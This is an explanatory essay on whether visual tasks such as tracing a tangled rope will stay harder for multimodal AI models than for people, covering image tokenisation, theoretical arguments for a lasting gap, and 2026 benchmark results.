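# Will visual reasoning stay harder for AI than for people?

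## What is being claimed, and how models process images

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images or video as well as text and usually answers in text. Such models now do very well on exams meant for experts. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8% on MMMU, a set of about 11,500 college-level questions with pictures. But they also fail visual tasks that almost any adult can do, and it is unclear whether that gap will last.

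Following one rope through a tangle to its end is such a task. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses realistic pictures of a tangled rope with labels along its length. The viewer starts at a green S, follows the rope through every crossing to the far end, and lists the labels in order. Three people each answered all five versions correctly, and they took about half a minute per question across the test's 17 kinds of task. None of six leading models from mid-2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, answered any of the five versions correctly.

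Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied a simpler version of the task, in which people judge whether two crosses on a screen lie on the same curve. People take longer the farther apart the crosses are along the curve, and *Cognitive programs* puts the average speed at about 40 degrees of visual angle per second (a thumb at arm's length covers roughly two degrees). So tracing is fast but sequential. *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans* contrasts it with recognising an object, which can happen almost at once.

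Brain recordings fit this. *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* (Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema, 2026) describes how neurons that respond to points on the traced curve begin to fire more strongly, first near the start and later farther along. This spread slows where a second curve runs close by. The paper's explanation is that the brain must then rely on neurons that each cover a very small area, so that the extra activity does not spill onto the wrong curve. Most of this evidence comes from monkeys, though *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity* used the same task with a human patient. The curves in the early experiments also had no crossings, so tracing a tangled rope requires more than these experiments measured.

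A model, by contrast, traces a line by describing it in text. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a puzzle in which three tangled lines connect three pieces of rubbish to three coloured bins. The model's description starts at the plastic cup, follows "the line to the left", goes down the outermost path, along the bottom and up to the green bin. This answer is wrong, although the description reads like a careful trace. The cup's line ends at the blue bin, and the model had swapped it with the apple core's. Chen and colleagues call this error track-switching, meaning that the description continues along the wrong line at a crossing. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that crossings may not be the only problem. In 18 runs on three tracing tasks, models usually lost the route within the first one or two steps and never completed a route exactly.

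### From pixels to words

Most current models handle a picture in much the same way. First, software shrinks the picture if it is too large and divides it into small squares, or patches. These are 28 by 28 pixels for Claude models, according to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for developers, and 32 by 32 for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's guide. Claude therefore divides a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels into 36 × 36 = 1,296 patches.

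The shrinking matters for thin ropes because two strands that run side by side can easily end up in the same patch. Anthropic limits both the longer side and the number of patches, and scales a picture to the largest size that satisfies both. For its newer models, a picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels shrinks to 2,576 by 1,449, so each patch covers about 42 by 42 pixels of the original.

Next, a neural network called the encoder turns the patches into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The encoder also passes information between patches, so each patch's vector reflects its surroundings. A small network called the connector then converts the vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Neither company's guide describes these parts, but the Chinese company Alibaba publishes the design of its Qwen models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that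 compresses each 2 by 2 block of vectors into one. The model also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, which gives finer detail a second route into the language model.

The language model receives all this in one sequence with the question. For an earlier Qwen model, *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the step very plainly: the patch vectors go into the model's context like any other token, a token being the unit of text (a word or part of one) that the model works with. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token it attends to the earlier ones, which means that it computes a weight for each and draws most on those with the highest weights. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) puts the whole process in one line:

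R = M(p(v(I)), l(Q))

Here I is the image, v the encoder, p the connector, Q the question, l the step that encodes the question, M the language model and R the written response. The image goes through v and p once, before the model starts writing. This may limit what the model can do, but such a limit does not follow from the formula alone. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the model can shift its attention among the fixed image tokens as it writes, which would be a way of looking at the image again.

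Some models can generate images, while others, such as Claude, cannot. Many models that only interpret images learn solely by predicting text, using the image as context, according to *Decoupled Vision-Language System for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2026). To get one model to both interpret and generate images, developers often replace each visual vector with an entry from a fixed list, so that each piece of an image has a number, as a word does. The model can then learn to predict the next item, whether it is text or part of an image. In another arrangement, which OpenAI offers, the language model calls a separate image model as a tool.

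In principle, a model with image output could solve the rope puzzle by drawing over the rope, without describing the route in words. Chen and colleagues tested three image generators this way on mazes and line-connecting puzzles, and none produced a correct drawing.

The software around a model, its harness, may let it crop and enlarge part of a picture. The encoder processes the enlarged part as a new image, so the same pixels get more tokens. But the crop alone doesn't show where it was in the picture. In a test on 50 images, *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) asked a Qwen model to locate a cropped detail in the complete picture. The model succeeded 72% of the time when it had the complete picture as well as the crop, and 40–58% of the time when it had only an enlarged crop.

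A harness may also let the model write and run code. Zhang and colleagues gave their test to three such systems, which took 12 to 15 minutes an item and did better than models without tools, mostly on tasks other than tracing. On one tracing item, the script jumped to a crossing strand and stopped early, and the system submitted the shortened route without detecting the error. So the claim that "AI cannot follow a rope" is incomplete without a description of the AI's harness.

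### Perception, reasoning and likeness to people

Visual perception means recovering what an image shows, such as shapes, counts, positions and connections. Visual reasoning means drawing conclusions from relations in the image, including conclusions about what it implies but does not show. By these definitions, following a rope is perception, even though it takes many steps, because the image shows the connection. Counting a pile of blocks when some are hidden behind others takes both perception and reasoning.

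Perception and reasoning can each fail while the other works. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the viewer counts the enclosed regions in a network of lines. A GPT-5.5 system with code tools reasoned correctly, using Euler's formula, which gives the number of regions in a connected network as edges minus nodes plus one. But it misperceived the picture, counting 67 edges and 56 nodes instead of 77 and 68, so it answered 12 instead of 10.

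The reverse case, in which a model perceives correctly but reasons badly, is harder to establish. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) asked models to describe and then solve 209 picture puzzles that lend themselves to description in words. When another AI model judged the description correct, the strongest models still got about 9–12% of the answers wrong. Some of these apparent reasoning errors may be perception errors that the judge missed, since it disagreed with human annotators on about 7% of the descriptions.

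Perception can fail at more than one point between pixels and words. The AllSpark Team made strips that spanned ten image tokens and contained between 6 and 20 objects. A simple classifier, trained on the encoder's output, counted the objects correctly in every test strip. The language model, working from the same tokens, was right 93–100% of the time for six or eight objects, 26.7% for ten, and never for twelve or more. The encoder's output therefore contained enough information to recover the count, but the language model often failed to report it. The test covered only one model and one artificial kind of picture, and the classifier had been trained on that same kind.

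Matching people's accuracy is also different from working the way people do. OpenAI's o3 model, with a tool for running code and manipulating images, correctly answered 96.4% of the 3D puzzles with realistic pictures that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues set. People scored 96.7% on a sample of those puzzles. Without the tool, o3 scored 48.6%. With it, o3 matched people by a method that none of them used, but only on the puzzles with realistic pictures. On abstract 3D puzzles, o3 with the tool scored 35.2%, while people scored 85%.

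Mollard and colleagues built a small network that picks out the blue dot lying on the same curve or object as a red one. It spreads activity along a curve much as the visual cortex does, and it predicts how long people take on the task. They trained it on short curves, and it then handled longer curves and solid shapes. But this task is all it does, so it has almost none of people's general ability.

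### The three claims

People who say that vision will stay hard for AI may mean any of three things. All three concern accuracy, so a model that answered every rope puzzle correctly would succeed even if its method were unlike a person's. Each also needs a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same questions under stated conditions.

The fixed-task claim is that a particular visual task, named in advance, will stay harder for AI than for people. One model refutes the claim if it reaches the human baseline on new examples of the task by the claim's end date, using only the tools the claim allows. If there is no end date, the claim can never be proven, because a later model could still succeed.

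The examples have to be new because published ones may be in the training data. There also have to be enough of them. Zhang and colleagues published five items per task, and a model that is right only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of getting all five right. But their test comes from generators, which are programs that can produce any number of new tasks with known answers. The claim should also specify how broad the task is, since a model might do well on ropes drawn by one generator and fail on a photograph of real rope.

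The open-class claim is that people will always be able to find human-easy visual tasks on which AI fails, though the tasks will change. A human-easy task is one that ordinary adults without special training answer correctly almost every time. No finite set of observations can strictly refute this claim, because of the word "always". A testable version has to specify a period and an amount of searching. For example, one version would be refuted if several independent teams with access to the best models of the day spent two years looking for a human-easy task with a clear gap between people and AI, and found none that held up on new examples.

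The claim covers only tasks that people find easy. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks so that no short description of the image is enough to answer them, and they expect to have to tighten the tasks as models get better at describing images. If the tighter tasks are hard for people too, they no longer support the claim. The claim could still be true if AI beat people at most visual work, as long as a few odd tasks stayed easy for people and hard for AI.

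The lag claim is that AI's visual abilities will keep trailing its abilities in text and code, whether or not they pass the human level. Comparing models with people is therefore not enough to test it. The claim would be refuted if models were equally accurate on the same problems presented as pictures and as text, as long as the problems were hard enough that neither score was near 100%. Because the claim is about a trend, that result would have to hold across several kinds of task and over at least two or three successive generations of models.

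Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made a rough version of this measurement by giving models a verified written description along with each picture. LLaVA-1.6, a weak model, gained between 10 and 42 points depending on the type of puzzle, while the much stronger GPT-4o gained between 2 and 6. The lag therefore appears to be shrinking. However, they left out the 3D and rotation puzzles because they could not describe them in words without losing information or giving away the solution, and the lag may be largest on those puzzles.

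Suppose that next year a model traces Zhang and colleagues' ropes as well as people do, on thousands of new pictures. The fixed-task claim about those ropes would then be false. The open-class claim would be unaffected, because its defenders need only some other task that people still do better, perhaps judging whether a loose knot would come undone if someone pulled both ends. The lag claim may also still hold if models had moved ahead in text and code in the meantime. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Zhang and colleagues describe several earlier tests of basic vision as largely saturated, and the same paper introduces tasks on which current models score close to zero.

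### What "persistent" can mean

The word "persistent" causes similar confusion, because a gap measured today may not last. The measurement applies to particular models, with particular tools, on a particular date. The rope result is one such measurement, and OpenAI's guide already lists a newer model than the one Zhang and colleagues tested.

A gap that lasts through several model generations is a different finding. Establishing it for one task requires testing each generation on new examples of that task, with the same rules about tools. A series of different tests, each hard for the models of its year, is instead evidence for the open-class claim.

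The claim that no amount of training would close the gap is much stronger, and test scores alone cannot establish it. Chen and colleagues see "a systemic limitation" in their results and suggest that progress may need new architectures or new training methods. That is a reasonable guess, but if better training is enough, the gap was never permanent. They also collected 1,400 training examples to test how much training changes the scores. Even if that training had not helped at all, the result would count against only one training method on one model. Showing that every method must fail would require an argument about what the architecture can and cannot compute.

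## Theoretical arguments for a lasting gap

Anyone who expects the gap to last needs a reason why models should keep failing, and the oldest such reason comes from robotics.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already play checkers and take intelligence tests at an adult's level, while nobody could give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. His explanation was evolutionary. Applied to vision, the argument runs:

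1. Evolution has refined vision for hundreds of millions of years and has had far less time to work on abstract reasoning.
2. Skills this old run unconsciously, so people cannot say how they see.
3. Engineers struggle to build a skill that nobody can describe.
4. Therefore vision will stay harder for machines than abstract reasoning.

Current models seem to fit, with what Chen and colleagues call an "inverted profile of competence".

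Premise 3 is the weak one. It made sense in 1988, when programmers wrote most rules by hand, but a network that learns from examples doesn't need a description of the skill. People cannot explain how they recognise a face either, yet Chen and colleagues list recognising people and places among the things models now do well.

Moravec's paradox also predicts that AI will find people's unconscious skills harder than their conscious ones, but vision language models have shown the opposite pattern. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, asked four models whether a picture of red circles also contained a green one. People do this instantly, because the odd circle seems to pop out. All four models were perfect, even with 50 red circles, but they did much worse on searches that people carry out slowly, object by object.

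Models don't do well at every kind of fast intuition, though. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested quick everyday inferences, including some whose basis people find hard to put into words, and the best model scored far below people. So we can infer little about whether a model will have a skill from the fact that people use it unconsciously.

Moravec's paradox also has a selection problem. Discussions of it rarely mention tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as reading a clearly printed number, or tasks that are hard for both. To establish the paradox as a general law, researchers would need to choose a sample of skills before knowing how machines perform on them. Moravec himself didn't expect the gap to last. He thought robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years.

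### Core knowledge

A related argument concerns what infants start with. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that infants understand by three to four months that a hidden object still exists. In *Core Knowledge* (2007), the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler explain such findings by proposing that people are born with a few separate systems, including one for objects and one for space. The object system treats things as wholes that move along connected paths and affect each other only by contact. The argument for a lasting gap adds a claim about training:

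1. Infants begin life with systems that represent objects and space.
2. Later visual reasoning builds on these systems.
3. A multimodal model starts without them and must learn everything from data.
4. The data that models learn from do not teach what these systems supply.
5. Therefore models will keep failing at tasks that depend on them.

Psychologists still argue about premise 1, since even a three-month-old infant has had three months of visual experience. But the conclusion depends more on premise 4, and there is some direct evidence against it. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision language models (another name for multimodal models) keep track of objects by position. The model gives each object a kind of internal label that depends on where the object is, whatever its colour or shape, although nobody designed it to do so. These labels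 do part of what Spelke and Kinzler's object system does, which is to treat a thing as one thing regardless of its appearance.

The learned version is unreliable, and Assouel and colleagues trace some of the models' errors directly to its failures. But the models do have such a system, and more or better training could plausibly make it reliable.

The argument also covers only some visual reasoning tasks. It applies most clearly to questions about physical objects, such as Guo and colleagues' example of whether a car will fit between two parked ones. It applies much less to finding exact copies of a squiggle among dozens of others. Infants can't do that, and adults who can do it have had years of practice at looking.

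### The language bottleneck

Other arguments start from the model's design instead of human history. One concerns the fact that most models reason in words:

1. For some pictures, the answer depends on exact positions and shapes.
2. No short description in words preserves them.
3. A model answers from such a description.
4. Therefore the model loses information that it needs.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with twenty dots scattered at random. The dots form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), each with its own distance and direction. A description like "a cluster at the top left and a few stray dots below" leaves out nearly all of these distances and directions.

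But there is no need to write down all 190 relations, because they follow from the positions of the twenty dots, which take only 40 numbers. Suppose one dot is at (412, 87) and another at (430, 110), in pixels from the top left corner. The second is 18 pixels to the right and 23 pixels lower, at a distance of √(18² + 23²) ≈ 29 pixels. Twenty short lines of text, one per dot, are enough to work out every other pair the same way.

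Models can write such lists. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trained models to go through pictures of 50 coloured letters, writing down each letter's coordinates, shape and colour until they found the target. So premise 2 is true of short, ordinary descriptions but not of long, exact ones. The difficulty is getting the coordinates accurate enough. If a model misplaces each dot by ten pixels, its list will still show which dots are far apart, but it may swap two that are close together. Tangled ropes need longer lists than dots do, because Zhang and colleagues draw them as smooth curves with dozens of bends.

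Premise 3 is wrong about how the models work, because the image vectors stay available while the model writes. Haputhanthri and colleagues confirmed that Molmo, an open model trained to point at objects by writing their coordinates, uses the vectors in this way. As Molmo wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrated on the matching object, although its training had never specified where attention should go. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, Molmo became more likely to write the second object's coordinates. What it wrote therefore depended on which part of the image it was attending to at that moment.

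A better version of the argument is that a model can consult the original image but has to put its intermediate results into words. A person can check whether two shapes match by picturing one of them rotated, whereas a model has to describe the rotation.

Some experimental models have a way around this. Partway through an answer, they produce a few vectors that stand for an intermediate image, then return to text. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four such models by replacing these vectors with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated picture, or by skipping them altogether. On both main benchmarks, every model had at least one such replacement that left its accuracy within about two percentage points of normal, so the models were mostly making little use of this non-verbal channel.

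Viveiros and colleagues blame the training data. The intermediate images were mostly crops of the original picture, so they gave the model no information that was not already in the picture. The researchers therefore trained a model on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, with an intermediate image that showed the rotation. It scored 86% when they supplied the correct vectors, but only 33% with the vectors it produced itself, where guessing would give 25%. So a model can learn to use a mental picture, at least on this kind of puzzle, but this one could not yet produce its own. Removing the words is evidently not enough, which fits with Chen and colleagues' finding that image generators failed to draw a correct route through a maze.

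### Active observation

People look at one part of a picture, form a guess, and then look at another part to check it. Zhang and colleagues trace this idea through several decades of research. Early work found that people's eyes move differently over the same painting depending on what they want to know. In 1988, computer vision researchers pointed out that some problems, such as working out an object's shape from its shading, have a definite solution only if the observer controls the camera. Looking in the right place matters for experts too. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists had never looked directly at about 30% of the nodules they missed.

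The argument is then:

1. Many visual tasks require an observer to decide where to look next on the basis of what it has found so far.
2. People do this by moving their eyes.
3. A model encodes the image once, before it starts to reason.
4. Therefore a model cannot decide where to look next, and it fails at these tasks.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. People have to move their eyes partly because only a small area at the centre of the retina picks up fine detail. An encoder doesn't have this problem because it handles the whole picture at the same resolution. The 1988 argument is also about an observer who can get a new view of a scene, and moving one's eyes over a photograph gives no new view because everything in it is already there. A model needs a way to select among the parts of the image, and attention can provide one. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the question as one about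 models' behaviour rather than their architecture.

Haputhanthri and colleagues found this behaviour in one model, Molmo, which goes through the objects in a picture in a fixed order when it counts them. When the researchers shifted its attention from one object to a later one, it carried on from there and skipped those in between. When they shifted its attention back to an object it had already counted, it went on to objects it had not yet counted instead of starting again from there. Where Molmo looked next therefore depended on a record of where it had already been. This is a simple form of active observation, in a small model on counting tasks. It is unclear whether the leading models do anything similar when they trace a rope, but their results suggest that they don't do it reliably.

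A model that encodes an image only once cannot use detail that the encoder never received. If shrinking the image merges two strands, attention cannot separate them, although a harness that crops the original can. Similarly, a model cannot attend to a moment in a video that falls between two sampled frames, and Guo and colleagues gave models that cannot take video directly at most 500 evenly spaced frames. A robot has to move to find out what is behind a box, so the argument is much stronger for robots than for models that answer questions about a still image.

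### The binding problem

A system that records only which colours and shapes are present cannot distinguish a picture of a red square and a blue circle from one of a blue square and a red circle. The binding problem is how to keep track of which feature belongs to which object.

A system could avoid it by having a separate code for every combination. But ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes would then require 1,000 codes instead of 30, and nothing that the system learned about red triangles would help it with red squares. Campbell and colleagues build their argument on this trade-off:

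1. A system that generalises well uses shared codes for features such as colour and shape.
2. When it processes many objects at once, the shared codes interfere and features end up attached to the wrong objects.
3. People avoid this by attending to objects one at a time, which models do not do.
4. Therefore models confuse objects in crowded pictures that people handle easily.

People make the same mistakes when they have to answer quickly. If they see a green square and a red circle for a moment, they sometimes report a red square.

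Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. In one task, a model had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone identified it. The models were right about 90% of the time with five objects and became much less accurate as the number rose. In another task, the models described scenes that differed in how easily features could get mixed up. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle make a risky set, because a viewer may wrongly report a yellow X. The models made more errors when a scene contained more such sets. Splitting a picture into several images helped. On a puzzle about pairs of shapes, GPT-4v rose from 91% to 99% when each pair came as a separate image.

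Haputhanthri and colleagues later looked for the cause inside one model, Qwen2.5-VL. They measured how similar its internal codes were for different coloured letters. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared codes and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate codes. While searching a picture, the model also attended mostly to wrong objects that shared a feature with the target. Premises 1 and 2 therefore look right, at least for this model.

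That leaves premise 3. Campbell and colleagues had predicted that ordinary extra training would fix binding errors only by making models generalise worse, and that models should instead learn to process objects one by one. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this by training one version of Qwen2.5-VL to answer directly and another to point to each object before answering. Both learned to find a single target almost perfectly. When the pictures contained several targets, which ought to make the search easier, only the pointing version still did well. For counting, the researchers trained both versions on pictures with up to ten objects, then tested them on pictures with 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on the larger counts, while the pointing version still handled them.

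So at least one model of the usual design can learn to attend to objects one at a time, and doing so largely removes the errors. But the researchers had to generate worked examples of pointing for each task, and they doubt that this would be practical for a wide range of tasks. Both versions also struggled with photographs, even for numbers of objects they had seen in training.

Writing more does not by itself prevent binding errors. Campbell and colleagues told their models to describe each shape before answering, which let the models go through the picture one object at a time, but they still made these errors. Writing seems to help when each step fixes the model's attention on one object, and writing coordinates does this better than an ordinary description.

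It would help to know whether the encoder fails to record which features go together or the language model fails to use that information. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much of this information an encoder's output contains. Assouel and colleagues' findings suggest that much of the trouble comes later, in the mechanism that keeps track of objects.

### What a network can compute in one pass

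None of the arguments so far proves that anything is impossible. Computer scientists do have impossibility proofs for transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models and many image encoders. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey these proofs in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

The proofs compare a transformer to a circuit, meaning a network of simple logic gates arranged in layers. One class of circuits, called TC⁰, has a fixed number of layers however long the input is. Its gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority" (whether more than half of the inputs are on), and the number of gates may grow only as a polynomial in the length of the input. A circuit of this kind can compute what one transformer layer computes. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so stacking one such circuit for each layer gives a circuit that is also in TC⁰. A transformer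 that answers in one pass therefore cannot compute anything outside TC⁰, on the usual assumption that its numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input.

This bears on ropes because tracing is a connectivity problem. Treat each short stretch of line as a point, and link two points if one stretch continues into the other. To trace the line is to find out which points a chain of links connects to the start. The argument is then:

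1. A transformer that answers in one pass can compute only what is in TC⁰.
2. Deciding whether two points are connected, in networks of any size, is not in TC⁰.
3. Tracing a line requires deciding this.
4. Therefore no transformer can trace lines of every length in one pass.

Premise 1 is a theorem, but Premise 2 is unproved, though *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes it as a common conjecture among researchers. Most experts would be astonished if TC⁰ contained every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has ruled out even that.

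The words "every length" are a bigger weakness, because real pictures have a limited size. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), a transformer can solve connectivity if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is very slow. To see why, suppose each round of computation joins every known stretch of line to the next, doubling its length. After 11 rounds, a stretch can cover 2¹¹ = 2,048 patches, more than the 1,296 patches Claude uses for a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. A round may take more than one layer, but large encoders have dozens of layers, and the language model adds more. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a model of ordinary size could trace any rope that fits in such a picture.

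A related result shows how little these proofs can mean in practice. If a transformer's numerical precision stays fixed as its input grows, it can compute only what a smaller class of circuits, without majority gates, can compute. Mathematicians have proved, without relying on any conjecture, that this class cannot compute majority. So no such transformer can tell, for boards of every size, whether more than half the squares are black, though for any given size one might still get it right every time.

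Step-by-step reasoning lifts the limit if there are enough steps. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input, so a longer answer involves a longer computation. The table gives the main results, from Kolaitis and Sengupta and from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). Some of these results assume a simplified form of attention.

| Steps written before answering, for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
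|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Every function that takes linear time, including some step-by-step problems that one pass probably cannot solve |
| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Following a line takes a number of steps roughly proportional to its length, so a model that writes one step for each crossing is well within what these results allow. The results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also assume that the model receives its input as exact symbols, whereas a model looking at a photograph must first work out which strand goes over which.

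The recorded failures also don't seem to fit this explanation. If the cause were a limit on computation, models should follow short ropes correctly and fail more often as ropes get longer, but the models Zhang and colleagues tested usually lost the route within a step or two. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* cites work in which leading language models solved small connectivity problems almost perfectly. This suggests that the difficulty starts with reading the picture.

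### A disputed proof about rotation

Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, apply the same mathematics to turning objects in three dimensions. Their argument is more ambitious, because it aims to show that an image encoder cannot represent such rotations properly at all:

1. A proper representation must mirror how rotations combine, so that turning the object changes the encoder's output in a matching way.
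2. An encoder that achieves this must in effect solve the "word problem", which is to decide whether a long sequence of rotations brings an object back to where it started.
3. For rotations in three dimensions, the word problem is not in TC⁰ (another unproved but widely held conjecture).
4. An encoder with a fixed number of layers is limited to TC⁰.
5. Therefore it cannot represent rotations in three dimensions properly.

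The argument seems to go wrong at premise 2. The word problem is hard because it requires combining a long list of rotations. The encoder receives only a picture of the object after the last rotation, and whoever produced the picture has already combined them. The proof relies on only the 60 rotations that leave an icosahedron looking the same. An encoder that can recognise which of 60 positions a familiar object is in has no long calculation to do, however many rotations the object went through.

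Lyu and colleagues also tested existing encoders. They trained a simple linear map to predict how each encoder's output changes after one small movement, then applied the maps up to 20 times in a row. The errors for rotations in three dimensions were about 6 to 18 times as large as for sliding an object across the picture, and encoders with more layers did no better. This is a real weakness in these encoders, but the maps already fitted badly after a single movement. They explained about 32% of the variation for one type of rotation, compared with 79% for sliding. A limit on combining sequences of movements cannot explain a poor fit after only one. A more likely cause is that nobody trained these encoders to represent rotation in this way.

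Lyu and colleagues consider whether a model could reason step by step, and answer that small errors would compound with every step. This objection would be fair for a model that passes slightly inaccurate vectors from one step to the next. But a model that writes down which of the 60 positions the object is in starts each step from an exact value, so small errors do not build up, although it may still write down the wrong position.

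### Impossibility, difficulty and architecture

The arguments differ in what they would establish even if every premise were true, and in which systems they cover.

| Argument | What it would establish | Systems it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's paradox | Difficulty | Any machine that people have to design |
| Core knowledge | Difficulty | Systems that learn to see from data alone |
| Language bottleneck | Impossibility, for some pictures | Models that answer only from a short description |
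| Active observation | Impossibility, where the task needs a new view | Systems that receive one fixed set of images |
| Binding problem | Difficulty | Any system with shared codes that processes many objects at once, including human vision |
| Limits on one pass | Impossibility, for pictures of unlimited size | Transformers that answer without intermediate steps |

All three impossibility arguments in the table depend on restrictions that developers can remove. None of them applies to a system that writes out its steps, refers back to the image vectors as it writes, and can request an enlarged crop or a new view. These arguments could therefore support the fixed-task claim only in a narrow form, such as "no model will trace ropes of any length without writing intermediate steps".

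The arguments from difficulty fit the lag claim better. If vision is harder to engineer than reasoning in text, it could trail for a long time while both improve. But these arguments don't include an estimate of how long, and the pop-out results show that "vision" is too broad a category for such a forecast.

These arguments give the least support to the open-class claim, which requires a reason why new failures should keep turning up after developers have fixed the old ones. Moravec's paradox comes closest to providing one. If people have a great many visual skills that nobody has listed, developers won't think to train models on all of them, and testers can keep finding ones the developers missed. This argument works only if models don't pick up the unlisted skills while learning other things. Haputhanthri and colleagues' results are mixed on this point. A model that had learned to point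 could count more objects than it had seen in training, but it needed separate training for each new task.

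## Tests that people pass and models fail

Four tests from 2026 compare models with people on visual questions that need no special knowledge. For BabyVision, Chen and colleagues collected puzzles like those in textbooks for children under 12. The rope task of Zhang and colleagues comes from their test ActiveVision, which requires the viewer to look back at the picture many times. Humanity's Sixth Sense, by Guo and colleagues, covers things that a photograph or video clip implies but doesn't show. *HumanSightBench*, by Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), is the largest of the four and consists of short questions about everyday skills such as counting, reading and telling which way something faces.

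| Test | Month | Questions | People | People's score | Best model | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | January | 388 | 16 adults | 94.1% | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% |
| ActiveVision | July | 85 | 3 | 96.1% | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | October | 522 | 20 | 93.1% | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% |
| HumanSightBench | November | 2,876 | 3 adults per question | none | GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% (pass@3) |

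HumanSightBench has no human score because people's answers were used to choose the questions. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three adults each answered it correctly within 60 seconds. They also scored models more generously than the other teams, whose scores in the table are for single attempts. Their measure, pass@3, counts a question as solved if any of three attempts is right. Astra scored 65.6% on this measure. Its single-attempt score would be between about 22%, if it was right only once on each question it solved, and 65.6%, if it was right all three times.

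The best scores also come from models of different ages, so the table doesn't show which test is hardest.

### Following lines and matching shapes

ActiveVision has 17 kinds of task in three groups: counting things scattered over the whole picture, following a path, and comparing shapes or patterns in different places. In one comparison task, patches of beige fabric lie on a piece of linen, and the viewer counts those that exactly match an outline on a paper template. An image generator made each picture by redrawing a plain diagram as a realistic scene, with instructions to keep every position and shape the same.

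GPT-5.5 answered 9 of the 85 questions correctly and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. The other five models each got between two and seven questions right. The gap between people and models was largest on the five path-following tasks, where the three people got all 75 of their answers right and the six models got 5 of 150 right.

With only five pictures per task, a single zero means little, but chance can't explain zeros across so many tasks and models.

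Some low scores reflect a bias toward answering "same" as well as poor perception. In two tasks, the viewer lists the places where two panels differ. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort missed every real difference and never reported a false one, because it almost always answered that there were none. Zhang and colleagues think that models default to "same" when they cannot make out the details. A model that guessed more often might have found a few of the differences, but it would also have reported false ones.

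BabyVision also tests exact shapes. One puzzle shows a honeycomb with a gap and four pieces that might fill it. Gemini 3 Pro described the pieces in words, such as a "shoulder" on one and a narrow "neck" on another, and chose piece D, but the right piece was B. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model lost the exact outline by putting it into words. That fits the language bottleneck, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

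Gemini's results varied widely, even between tasks that sound alike. "Lines Observation" and "Connect the Lines" both involve following lines through crossings, but Gemini scored 83.3% on the first and 13.2% on the second. Adults scored 100% and 89.5%. A claim about a fixed task therefore needs a more specific description than "following lines".

The adults also found some of BabyVision hard, scoring 80% on finding identical figures and 77.8% on questions about unfolded cubes. Since these question types aren't easy for people, the best evidence for the open-class claim comes from types where the adults made no mistakes and every model did badly. For example, the adults scored 100% on counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden, while the best model scored 20.5%.

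Newer models do better on at least some line-following tasks. HumanSightBench has 25 line-tracing questions, and Astra solved 84% of them within three attempts, compared with 28% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhang and colleagues did not test Astra on their rope task.

### Counting

Counting was the models' weakest skill of the 21 in HumanSightBench. The best model, Astra, solved 27.5% of the 131 counting questions within three attempts, and the worst solved 4.6%.

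One question shows three egg trays and asks how many eggs they can hold. Another shows many coloured rings and asks how many are exactly the same colour as the one in a red box. The correct count of rings is 106. Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121, and the other models that Su and colleagues quote gave totals from 16 to 171. Their written reasoning often looked careful, going through the picture region by region with coordinates, but the coordinates didn't match real rings.

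Counting 106 rings in 60 seconds is a lot to ask, even though three people managed it, so the egg trays are better evidence of a gap between people and models on an easy task. The count must also be exact, so an answer of 105 would have scored the same as 16.

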